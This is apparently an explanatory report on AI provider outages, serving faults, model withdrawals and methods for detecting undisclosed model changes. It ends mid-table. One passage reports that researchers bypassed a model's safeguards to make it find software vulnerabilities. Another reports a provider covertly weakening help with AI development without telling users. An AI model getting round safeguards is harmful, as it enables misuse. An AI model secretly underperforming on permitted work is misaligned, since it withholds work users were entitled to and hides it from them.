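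OpenAI's notice also covers only ChatGPT and Codex. The interruptions at Anthropic and SpaceXAI affected their APIs, but OpenAI reported no fault in its own. The September 3 failures therefore affected three chatbots but perhaps only two of the services that other companies' agents depend on. A refund agent set up to switch from Claude to OpenAI's API may have worked all morning.

Some reports listed Google's Gemini as a fourth service that failed that morning. Users complained about it, but Google confirmed no outage, and CircleID found no matching event in Google's service history. Complaints are weak evidence when several providers are down, because users whose application has stopped working may not know which model it uses.

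### Whether one data centre stopped both Claude and Grok

The best candidate for a common cause is in Memphis. SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that makes Grok, apologised to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). SpaceXAI did not name the partners or explain what had gone wrong, though Elon Musk promised "corrective action".

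Anthropic is one of those partners. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), describes agreements from May 2026 that give Anthropic capacity across Colossus and Colossus II, SpaceX's large computing sites in the Memphis area. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. *Anthropic and SpaceX*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), reports that by October the agreements had grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

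The start times also suggest a shared cause in Memphis. Claude's errors began seven minutes before Grok's. If each company had an incident every five days on average, at random and independently, incidents at the two companies would start within seven minutes of each other about once in seven years. If all incidents fell within a 40-hour working week, this would happen every year or two. Both outages were also longer than most, which makes coincidence even less likely.

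The pattern of the Claude outage also fits the loss of one site. Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip in several companies' data centres, so losing one site would remove only part of its capacity. Some models would fail, others would keep working, and the failed ones would return one at a time as engineers found capacity for them at other sites. But a bad software update to some of the models could produce the same pattern.

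ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that Anthropic rented "all of the compute capacity" at Colossus 1, and Epoch AI's database of data centres, *Satellite Explorer*, lists Anthropic as the site's user. According to Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026), SpaceX rented it out after delays and mismatched chips made it hard to connect to the company's other sites. If Grok had moved out of Colossus 1, a fault confined to that building would not have stopped it. The fault would have to be in Colossus II, where both companies had capacity, or in something that served both sites, such as a network link.

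Anthropic has not confirmed any of this. It told reporters that it had an infrastructure issue, named no supplier, and declined to comment further to WIRED. It has blamed a supplier before, writing in *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service*, its notice about an outage on October 2, 2025, that an "upstream provider error" had triggered the problem. It did not name that provider. Its silence about Memphis is therefore evidence against a connection, but only slight evidence, because Anthropic gives no cause for most of its incidents.

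The Memphis outage is the established cause of Grok's failure and a likely but unconfirmed cause of Claude's. Nothing published connects it to OpenAI's. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were working normally, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outages that morning, although people at first suspected the large cloud and network companies.

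Whatever happened in September, the leases give competing providers a shared and growing failure domain. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that Google agreed to rent about 110,000 chips from SpaceX from October 2026 to expand capacity for Gemini. If those chips are at the same sites, one fault there could disrupt Grok, Claude and Gemini together. A firm that chose Gemini as its backup for Claude because Google and Anthropic compete would have no reason to suspect the shared risk.

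Either side can also end the leases by giving 90 days' notice, from January 2027 on one of Anthropic's agreements and from March on the other. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic could lose this capacity before the long-term capacity meant to replace it arrives. Ninety days is ample warning compared with an outage, but the company leasing out the capacity sells a rival model.

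### Whether displaced users overloaded ChatGPT

OpenAI's errors began 80 minutes after Claude's. ITPro reports that users on X theorized that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The load calculation in the discussion of financial theory shows that this could happen to providers with little spare capacity.

The timing of the recovery counts against the idea that visitors from other services were the main problem. OpenAI says it had fixed the routing error by 8:17, when Grok was still down and several Claude models had yet to recover. If the visitors had been the main problem, it should have lasted until they could go back. A routing mistake had also caused OpenAI's July 14 outage, so such errors can happen without an outside trigger. An OpenAI incident that starts during another provider's outage isn't very surprising either. OpenAI has an incident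 every five days on average. If Anthropic had a three-hour outage equally often, about two OpenAI incidents a year would start during one by chance. OpenAI's incidents also come in bursts.

Extra demand could still have made things worse. A routing system that sends too much traffic to one group of machines does more damage when traffic is heavy, and the slow errors after 8:17 would be consistent with an overloaded service. Codex was probably more vulnerable to extra demand than ChatGPT. In July, OpenAI had 900 million weekly users but only 10 million "agentic users", according to The Next Web, so programmers leaving Claude's coding tool would have increased Codex's user base by a larger percentage than people leaving Claude's chatbot would have increased ChatGPT's.

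OpenAI has since marked the incident "Write-up published". The routing explanation comes from its statement on the day, which gives no traffic figures. That explanation would be much more plausible if a minute-by-minute count of requests showed a sharp rise between 6:23 and 7:43, before the first errors.

### Customers who already had more than one provider

Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several companies, also went down. It blamed the Grok and Claude outages, according to 9to5Google. OpenAI's models kept working for more than an hour after Grok and Claude failed, so access to another provider was evidently not enough to keep Cursor running. A tool that offers several models can still stop if its users' tasks are tied to one of them, or if an internal step, such as searching the code, always calls the same model.

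Cursor was an unusual customer, however. It had trained its own model on SpaceX's machines, and SpaceX had announced in June that it was buying Cursor. Cursor may itself have been one of the "compute partners", in which case it could have lost more than access to Grok and Claude.

Duke University's *AI* (2026), a log kept by the university's technology office, shows that the office was tracking failures that morning in both Claude and OpenAI's services, which the university offers to its staff and students. At 11:33 a.m. Pacific time, the office confirmed that OpenAI's services were back, more than an hour and a half after OpenAI had closed its incident. People who waited for the university's confirmation lost more time than either provider's record shows.

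To expose such problems earlier, Ticong recommends that a team remove its main model from a workflow on an ordinary day and check whether employees can finish the same task without asking for new access or rewriting their instructions. For the shop, that would mean switching off the refund agent's usual model on a quiet afternoon and watching the next ten refunds.

### Three cloud failures with known causes

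In 2025, three failures at cloud and network companies disrupted many unrelated services, and the operator published the cause of each. Willison quotes the central passages of all three accounts in *10 posts tagged "postmortem"*.

#### Google Cloud, June 12, 2025

Google's cloud uses a system called Service Control to check each incoming request against the customer's permissions and usage limits. On May 29, Google added code to it for a new kind of limit. Engineers released the code one region at a time, but it ran only if a certain kind of policy existed. None did yet, so every region passed without running the code.

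On June 12, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change with blank fields went into the database. Google copies this data to all its regions within seconds because limits apply worldwide. Service Control read the blank fields in every region and crashed, then crashed again after restarting. The code had no error handling for blank fields and no switch that would have let Google turn it on gradually. The staged release had protected against bad code but not against bad data, because Google did not release data in stages.

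According to Google, engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had disabled the faulty code everywhere after about 40. Most regions then recovered. In the large Iowa region, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read. The copies did not wait random intervals before trying again, and full recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes. The same mechanism kept OpenAI's authentication system down in April 2026.

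The fault spread beyond Google's own customers. OpenAI reported problems with single sign-on and some other login methods. A Cloudflare storage product that partly relied on another company's cloud failed, as did several services built on it. A firm that used Cloudflare could have been affected even if it had never bought anything from Google.

#### Amazon's US-East-1 region, October 19 and 20, 2025

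DynamoDB is a database that many of Amazon's other cloud services use. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. Amazon keeps DynamoDB's addresses up to date with a program called the DNS Enactor, which applies successive address plans. For safety, three copies run independently in separate groups of data centres.

The copies existed to keep the service running if one of them failed, but the outage happened because two of them were working at the same time. One copy had fallen unusually far behind. A second copy applied the newest plan and began deleting old ones, just as the slow copy applied its much older plan over the new one. The second copy then deleted that older plan because of its age. The plan was in use by then, so deleting it removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

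The disruption lasted 14 and a half hours, although Amazon restored the addresses in under three. The rest of the delay came from systems that depended on DynamoDB. One of them tracks the physical servers that host customers' virtual machines and must regularly renew its hold on each server, which it could not do while DynamoDB was unreachable. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew so many holds at once that the attempts expired before it could finish them, and it had to start them again. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, then had to clear a backlog of network settings for new machines.

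Perplexity, an AI search company, went down, and its chief executive blamed Amazon. A company like this can buy models from several providers and still run its own website, accounts and records in one region of one cloud, so switching models would not restore them if that region failed.

#### Cloudflare, November 18, 2025

Many websites route their visitors through Cloudflare, which blocks attacks and unwanted automated traffic. Its bot-detection software uses a file of characteristics to look for. A change to database permissions caused the query that builds this file to return duplicate entries, which doubled the file's size. Cloudflare then sent the file to every machine in its network. The file exceeded the software's fixed size limit, so the software failed and visitors got error pages.

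At first the network repeatedly failed and recovered, which made engineers suspect an attack. Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes, and only some parts of the database had received the permissions change, so a good file sometimes replaced a bad one. Once the engineers identified the file as the cause, they stopped distributing it and installed an older copy. Most traffic was flowing again a little over three hours after the outage began, and everything was back to normal after nearly six.

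ChatGPT and Claude both became unreachable for many users, though their models may have been running normally. Of the three failures, this is the clearest example of one fault disrupting two competing model providers. It also shows why a firm choosing a backup provider should ask about more than data centres, since two providers can own separate chips in separate buildings and still depend on the same company to connect users to their services.

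Each of the three operators either sent a change everywhere within seconds or minutes or deleted something a whole region depended on. At Google and Amazon, correcting the original mistake took less time than restarting dependent systems without letting them overwhelm each other. An AI provider can have the same trouble. Anthropic wrote in its notice about October 2, 2025 that the supplier's error "exposed an unexpected issue" in Anthropic's own infrastructure, which also slowed the recovery. The outage lasted two and a half hours, and Anthropic took another hour and a half to confirm that everything was stable.

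### Why a few coincidences cannot give a reliable correlation

A firm that pays for a backup provider wants to know how often the backup will fail at the same time as the main one. Memorable joint outages are a poor basis for estimating this, partly because they are badly documented.

The OECD's database of AI incidents, which has machine-written summaries, contains two entries for the outage of September 3, 2026. OECD's *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026) dates it to June 3, 2024, includes Cursor and mentions a possible link to Microsoft's cloud. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* includes Gemini instead of Cursor and says the companies confirmed the disruptions, although Google did not. Anyone counting entries would find two events more than two years apart.

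Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all had problems on the morning of June 4, 2024. ChatGPT was down from 7:33 to 10:17 a.m. Pacific time. The article says only that the other two recovered more quickly, so the length of the overlap is unknown. Perplexity also offers other companies' models, so their failures could have caused its own. OpenAI traced its April 20, 2026 outage, an authentication overload, to its own systems, so trouble at another provider that day would not be evidence of a common cause.

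Even perfect records of a few events would leave a wide range of possible answers. Suppose provider A is down for a fraction a of the time, provider B for a fraction b, and both at once for a fraction q. The correlation between their outages is:

r = (q − ab) / √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

In the 90 days to September 4, 2026, official uptime was 99.4% for claude.ai and 99.64% for ChatGPT. If the whole service was down during all of the remaining time, claude.ai was down for about 778 minutes and ChatGPT for about 467. If the outages were independent, they would be expected to overlap for about three minutes. The table shows how the estimate changes if September 3 was the only overlap.

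| Overlap counted | Period | Correlation | Chance that ChatGPT is down when claude.ai is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (as if September 3 had not happened) | 90 days | about 0 | 0% |
| 34 minutes | 90 days | 0.05 | 4% |
| 93 minutes | 90 days | 0.15 | 12% |
| 93 minutes | One year at the same uptime | 0.03 | 3% |

The whole result comes from one morning. The estimate varies threefold depending on when OpenAI's outage is assumed to have ended, and it falls by more than 75% if the period is a year instead of three months. Choosing those three months because they contain a famous coincidence raises the estimate. The 93 minutes all came from the same few faults, so they don't count as 93 separate pieces of evidence.

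Estimates of how often several providers have outages at once would become more precise only slowly as more cases were recorded. If these simultaneous outages happen at random, a record of three is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a long-run average of 0.6 to 9 per period of the same length. With 20, the range is about 12 to 31. The industry may take many years to produce 20 well-documented cases, and by then the providers will have changed their data centres, software and suppliers.

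News reports are also a biased sample, because journalists cover outages that hit three chatbots on the same morning but not those where Claude is down and ChatGPT is working. An estimate of how often providers fail together has to include both kinds of outage.

Outages cluster in working hours, which complicates the comparison further. If all downtime fell within a 40-hour week, independent outages would overlap about four times as much as the simple calculation predicts, or for roughly 12 minutes in 90 days. The shop is without a backup whatever the cause, but the clustering matters to anyone trying to infer a shared supplier from the overlap.

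Better data would be fairly easy to collect. A monitoring program could send the same short request to every provider's API once a minute, from several locations, and keep every result for years. It would record when requests began to fail, which can be well before a company posts a notice. On September 3, OpenAI posted its notice 15 minutes after its errors began. The program would also distinguish API failures from chatbot failures, and one model's failures from another's. Analysts could then count the separate episodes in which two providers failed together, shift one provider's record by a few weeks, and count again. The shift keeps the weekday pattern but breaks any real connection between the failures, so the difference between the two counts estimates how much of the overlap is not explained by chance or the weekday pattern.

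Gateways and monitoring companies such as OpenRouter and Datadog already handle or record calls to many providers, so they could probably produce something close to this from existing logs. They would need to check it against calls made directly to the providers, because a fault in a gateway looks like a failure of every provider behind it.

Outside monitoring can show how often providers fail together, but not why. To tell whether a shared supplier failed or users leaving one provider overloaded another, analysts would need each provider's traffic during other companies' outages and a list of the data centres, clouds and network companies each model depends on. Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester similarly told ITPro after September 3 that businesses cannot judge the chance of a repeat when providers do not explain what they have in common. A customer could ask for the list of suppliers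 before signing a contract, which would reveal a shared data centre before an outage.

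## Models degraded or withdrawn while in use

During an outage, the shop at least finds out that its refund agent has stopped. The agent can also keep running on a model that no longer behaves as it did when the shop tested it. Three layers shape what an agent does, and a change in any of them can alter the result:

- The weights are the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. A provider changes them when it puts a newly trained model behind an existing name.
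- The serving system is what the provider runs around the weights, including routing, chips, the code that picks each token, and filters that block risky requests.
- The harness, with its instructions and tools, may be the customer's own or one that the provider maintains.

OpenAI openly changes the weights behind the name chat-latest, which points to the newest model that paying ChatGPT users get. It last changed them on October 7, 2026, and recommends its GPT-6 models for production use instead. In two well-documented cases, however, quality declined while the weights stayed the same. Both involved Anthropic, which published a postmortem (an account of an incident, its cause and the repairs) after each.

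### Three serving faults in August and September 2025

Users began complaining about Claude's answers in early August 2025, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). At first the company could not tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it did not start investigating until late August. It found three separate faults.

The oldest was a routing error that began on August 5, according to the postmortem (McAllister, 2025). At first, it sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version with a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its machines misrouted many more requests. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people who used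 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

The routing was also sticky, so later messages in a conversation tended to follow the first one to the wrong server. If many shops had run refund batches of forty calls each during that worst hour, routing each call separately would have given nearly every batch some misrouted calls, about six on average. With perfectly sticky routing, all forty calls would have been misrouted in 16% of batches and none in the rest. Stickiness may help explain why some users complained bitterly while others noticed nothing.

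On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and syntax errors into code. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for eight.

The remaining fault was in how the serving system chose the next token. A model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software draws one at random from the most likely ones. Anthropic had split each model across tens of chips, which makes an exact search for the most likely tokens slow. It therefore used a faster approximate search that was allowed to miss a few unlikely ones. A bug in the compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this search miss the most likely token.

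Suppose the model is about to write a refund amount and assigns a probability of 97% to $40, 2% to $45 and 1% to everything else. If the search misses $40, the software draws from the remaining options, and the chance of $45 rises to 67%.

Anthropic had seen a symptom of this compiler bug in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. Removing it exposed the compiler bug. The same prompt could now work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests. It switched to the exact search, even though it was slightly slower.

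### Why tests missed the faults and who escaped them

A fault that affects few requests barely changes a model's score on ordinary evaluations, which measure how many questions it gets right. If a model normally scores 80%, a fault in 0.8% of requests can lower the score by at most 0.64 percentage points, less than the standard error of about 1.3 points from chance alone on a test of 1,000 questions. The 16% peak could have had a much larger effect, but it lasted an hour, and McAllister notes that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

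Anthropic also did not run its quality tests continuously on the systems that served customers, where the routing error occurred. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests (small automated checks of individual functions). A test that compared the approximate search with an exact one might have caught the compiler bug, but it might also have passed, because the bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

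Customers who bought Claude through a cloud company were largely unaffected by these faults. The routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, and the other two faults did not affect either service. Having a second way to reach the same model can therefore protect a firm from some serving faults as well as from login failures, if the firm notices the problem and switches. However, cloud customers waited longer for the routing repair. Anthropic fixed its own service on September 4, but FAUN.dev dates the repair to September 16 on Vertex AI and September 18 on Bedrock.

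Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, quoted by InfoQ, wondered whether running Claude on three kinds of chip was worth the downside for customers. Using three kinds probably made the faults harder to diagnose, because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. But a bug in the TPU compiler could not affect requests that ran on the other two.

### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

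Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the 2026 decline to three changes in the harness. The decline affected Claude Code and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit that other companies use to build agents.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Long thinking had made the program look frozen for some users, and in Anthropic's tests medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits. A message in the product explained the change, and users could switch back to high effort. Most kept the default, and some complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

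On March 26, Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. It intended to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug made the harness delete it again at every later turn. The model kept working without its reasons for earlier actions, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The same bug could affect the refund agent whenever it waited more than an hour for a manager's approval. Its record would still show that it had held back the eighth payment, but not its reasons for doing so.

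This bug got past human reviewers, automated reviews and several kinds of tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated changes made it harder for staff to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on April 10. Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later gave it the faulty code and enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

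On April 16, after weeks of testing had shown no harm, Anthropic instructed the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. While investigating complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

None of these changes affected Anthropic's API, so a company that had written its own harness got the same service as before, while one that used the Agent SDK could get a worse agent from the same model. Anthropic released the fixes in numbered versions of Claude Code, which suggests that a company could avoid some harness faults by testing each new version before installing it.

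| Change | Introduced | Repaired on Anthropic's own service | Days in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | September 2 | 8 |
| Compiler fault | August 25 or 26 | September 4 to 12 | 9 to 18 |
| Lower default effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Deleted reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
| Brevity instruction | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

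In both years, users complained before Anthropic knew what was wrong. Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), first described two of the serving faults on September 9, after they were fixed. Anthropic published its full explanation 43 days after the first fault in 2025 and 50 days after the first change in 2026. A shop that waited for the full explanation would have had about six or seven weeks of refunds to recheck. Independent monitoring can sometimes detect such changes sooner.

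### Safeguards that change the answer

Providers also limit some answers on purpose. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it disclosed in a 319-page safety document that the service would give deliberately weaker help with advanced AI development, without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, the company apologised within about a day and said it would make the limits visible. Less than seven weeks before the release, it had written in its Claude Code postmortem, "We never intentionally degrade our models."

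The average of 0.03% is a poor guide to the effect on any one customer. A company that builds AI training software might have had a large share of its requests weakened, while the shop would have had none. A hidden limit is also worse for an agent than a refusal, because the harness can detect a refusal.

Even limits that users can see can change which model does the work. In Claude's own products, when a filter flags a message to Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, a different model answers by default, though users can choose to have the request pause instead. A long task can therefore switch models partway through while every system is working normally. A filter can also change while the model's name stays the same, as when Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology filter to let more harmless requests through.

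### The June 2026 withdrawal

Three days after Fable 5 became available, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using it. The order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had released to a few cybersecurity partners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the order was a Commerce Department letter requiring an export licence, and that it applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

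The US government issued a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities and that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

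This time, customers who bought the model through another company also lost access. About four hours after the letter arrived, Amazon told Bedrock customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout its coding assistant, Copilot, on the same day. Older Claude models remained available.

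There is little evidence of what happened to customers. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026), from a small news site, reports that running sessions failed and that new requests went to the older Opus 4.8. CXM (2026) quotes the British MP Alistair Carns as saying that UK hospitals had been piloting the model and that companies had been testing it. Three days is too short for most firms to come to depend on a model, and many probably still had agents running on an older one. The same order would do much more damage if it applied to a model that firms had used for a year.

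Customers who moved to Opus 4.8 also had some trouble. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records 42 minutes of errors on the night of June 16, and The Next Web's *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) describes errors across several Claude models on June 23. Neither source gives a cause. Demand from customers who had left Fable 5 seems a less likely explanation than it would be after an outage, because Anthropic still had the machines that had run Fable 5 and could have reassigned them.

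The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says a new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, and the service sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A firm that had tested its coding agent in the first three days therefore got back a slightly different service under the same name.

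Anthropic's published API uptime for the 90 days to August 26 was 99.46%, even though that period includes the whole withdrawal of Fable 5. A firm that depended on Fable 5 was without it for about a fifth of that time.

The government also asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW. Two providers that share no machines or suppliers can still be subject to the same government. A firm worried about this risk could choose a backup model from another country, or an older model, since the restrictions in June applied to the newest ones.

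### How providers retire models

Providers announce most withdrawals in advance. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It gave about six months in the first half of 2025, but its six announcements from December 2025 to November 2026 all gave between 60 and 62 days. That is probably enough time for most companies to switch if they start at once, judging by the switching times in Marshall's report.

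OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months for specialised versions, but previews may get only two weeks. It makes an exception for safety and compliance concerns. On October 14, 2026, it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in its API, and its retirement page gives no reason for the shorter period. OpenAI (2026) gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice, announcing on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from the chatbot on February 13.

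Companies that resell models set their own dates for withdrawing them. GitHub (2026) gave one month's notice that Copilot would drop several models on September 1, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Anthropic's own API will serve Opus 4.5 until January 22, 2027, and Opus 4.6 until at least February. Copilot dropped Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same day, so a customer who used it as a backup for either Claude model lost the main model and the backup at once.

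Providers sometimes replace models automatically. Microsoft began upgrading standard deployments of GPT-4o on March 9, 2026, three weeks before retiring them, according to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*. Anthropic says that on its Enterprise plans, any default set to a Fable model moves to Fable 5.2 seven days after Fable 5.2 launches, unless an administrator opts out. Agents that depend on these models keep running, but on a new model that the customer may not have tested.

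Other replacements fail immediately. Some developers set a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses tokens, to zero for more consistent answers. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject that setting with an error. If a shop using it changed only the model's name in its software, every call would fail.

Retirements can also make agents more alike. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro, all of which will shut down on December 11, 2026. It recommends GPT-6 Luna for another six models. If customers follow this advice, agents that ran on ten different models will run on two, and a fault in either will affect more of them.

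A pinned version protects a customer from new weights until the model retires. Apidog's *How to Use Claude Fable 5 with Claude Code* explains that the short name "fable" moves to newer versions, while "claude-fable-5" always means that one model. A short name may not outlast the pinned version. A user asked in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, whether "gpt-5-mini" would keep working after its dated version shut down, but OpenAI's schedule shuts both down on the same day.

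Pinning a model version does not pin the serving system or the harness, which can still change. Anthropic lists only one version of Sonnet 4, dated May 14, 2025, so every Sonnet 4 request that went to the wrong servers in August 2025 was for a pinned model. Pinning also does not prevent a withdrawal like the one in June, when only a substitute that the customer had already tested could have kept an agent working reliably.

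## Measurements of undisclosed model changes

Complaints are weak evidence that a provider has changed a model. Users who complained that Claude had changed in 2025 and 2026 were right, but people also become harder to please. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. They counted only votes on pairs of models with fixed versions. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes in which visitors rated both answers bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month for the same pair. A firm therefore has to test its model's replies to know whether the model has changed.

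### Telling a change from chance

A model's replies vary even when the model has not changed, because it chooses each token partly at random and the probabilities shift slightly depending on which chip handles the request and which other requests are in the batch. Testers therefore compare two sets of replies and calculate the p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they see. Researchers often treat a p-value below 5% as evidence of a change.

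Suppose the shop sends its model the same ambiguous complaint 100 times in March and 100 times in April. The model approves a refund 62 times in March and 50 times in April. If the model had not changed, a gap of 12 percentage points or more would still appear about 10% of the time. With 1,000 requests each month and the same approval rates, a gap that large would appear less than once in a million times.

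A monitor that runs a separate test every hour and raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 5% will produce about 438 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changes.

### Early comparisons

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%.

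Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a change in behaviour is not a loss of capability. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June one almost always guessed "composite". In the programming test, the June version added text around its code, and the study's researchers had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

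The 84% and 51% come from a revised version of the study in which half the numbers are composite, so the original flaw does not explain them. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with a factor below 30, while the revised set included easy ones such as even numbers, which may be why the March version did better on it. James Zou, a co-author of the study, told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

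A change in a model's behaviour can harm an agent as much as a loss of capability. For example, a harness built to read a bare refund instruction may fail when the model adds a friendly sentence. The study compared two versions that OpenAI had openly dated, so it shows how much a model can change in three months but does not show that OpenAI changed one secretly.

To look for undisclosed differences, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared replies from commercial endpoints for four Llama models with replies from the weights Meta publishes. Their test checks whether replies from the two sources resemble each other as closely as replies from the same source do. Across a range of deliberate distortions, the test had a median detection rate of 77% with about ten samples per prompt. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints gave a different distribution of replies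 from Meta's weights.

That result concerns differences between hosts at a single point in time. It also depends on public weights, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release for their main models. An outsider who monitors one of those models can only compare the endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones.

### Log-probability tracking

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to make that comparison. Some endpoints return the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens along with the reply. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so 50% becomes −0.69 and 100% becomes 0. The method has five steps:

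1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" and request a single token of output. The endpoint returns log probabilities for the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens.
2. Repeat this until there are equal numbers of readings from two periods. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest value on that list.
3. Average each token's readings within each period.
4. Find the absolute difference between each token's two averages, then take the mean of those differences. This is S.
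5. Pool the readings, shuffle them into two groups of the original size many times, and recalculate S each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the real one.

If āᵢ is the average log probability of token i in a period, and n is the number of tokens, then:

S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ(first period) − āᵢ(second period)|

For example, suppose an endpoint returns only two tokens, "Hello" and "X", and a tester sends four requests on each of two days:

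| Request | "Hello", Monday | "X", Monday | "Hello", Tuesday | "X", Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.52 | −1.18 | −0.62 | −1.02 |
| 3 | −0.48 | −1.22 | −0.58 | −0.98 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| Average | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

The averages differ by 0.10 for "Hello" and 0.20 for "X", so S is 0.15. There are 70 ways to divide eight replies into two groups of four. Only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give an S of 0.15 or more, so the p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%.

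The probability of "Hello" fell from about 61% to 55%. A tester who saw only the chosen tokens would need around 1,000 replies from each day to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five small open models. Some had a little extra training, and others had random noise added to their weights or some weights removed. The accuracy below is the probability that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

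| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year |
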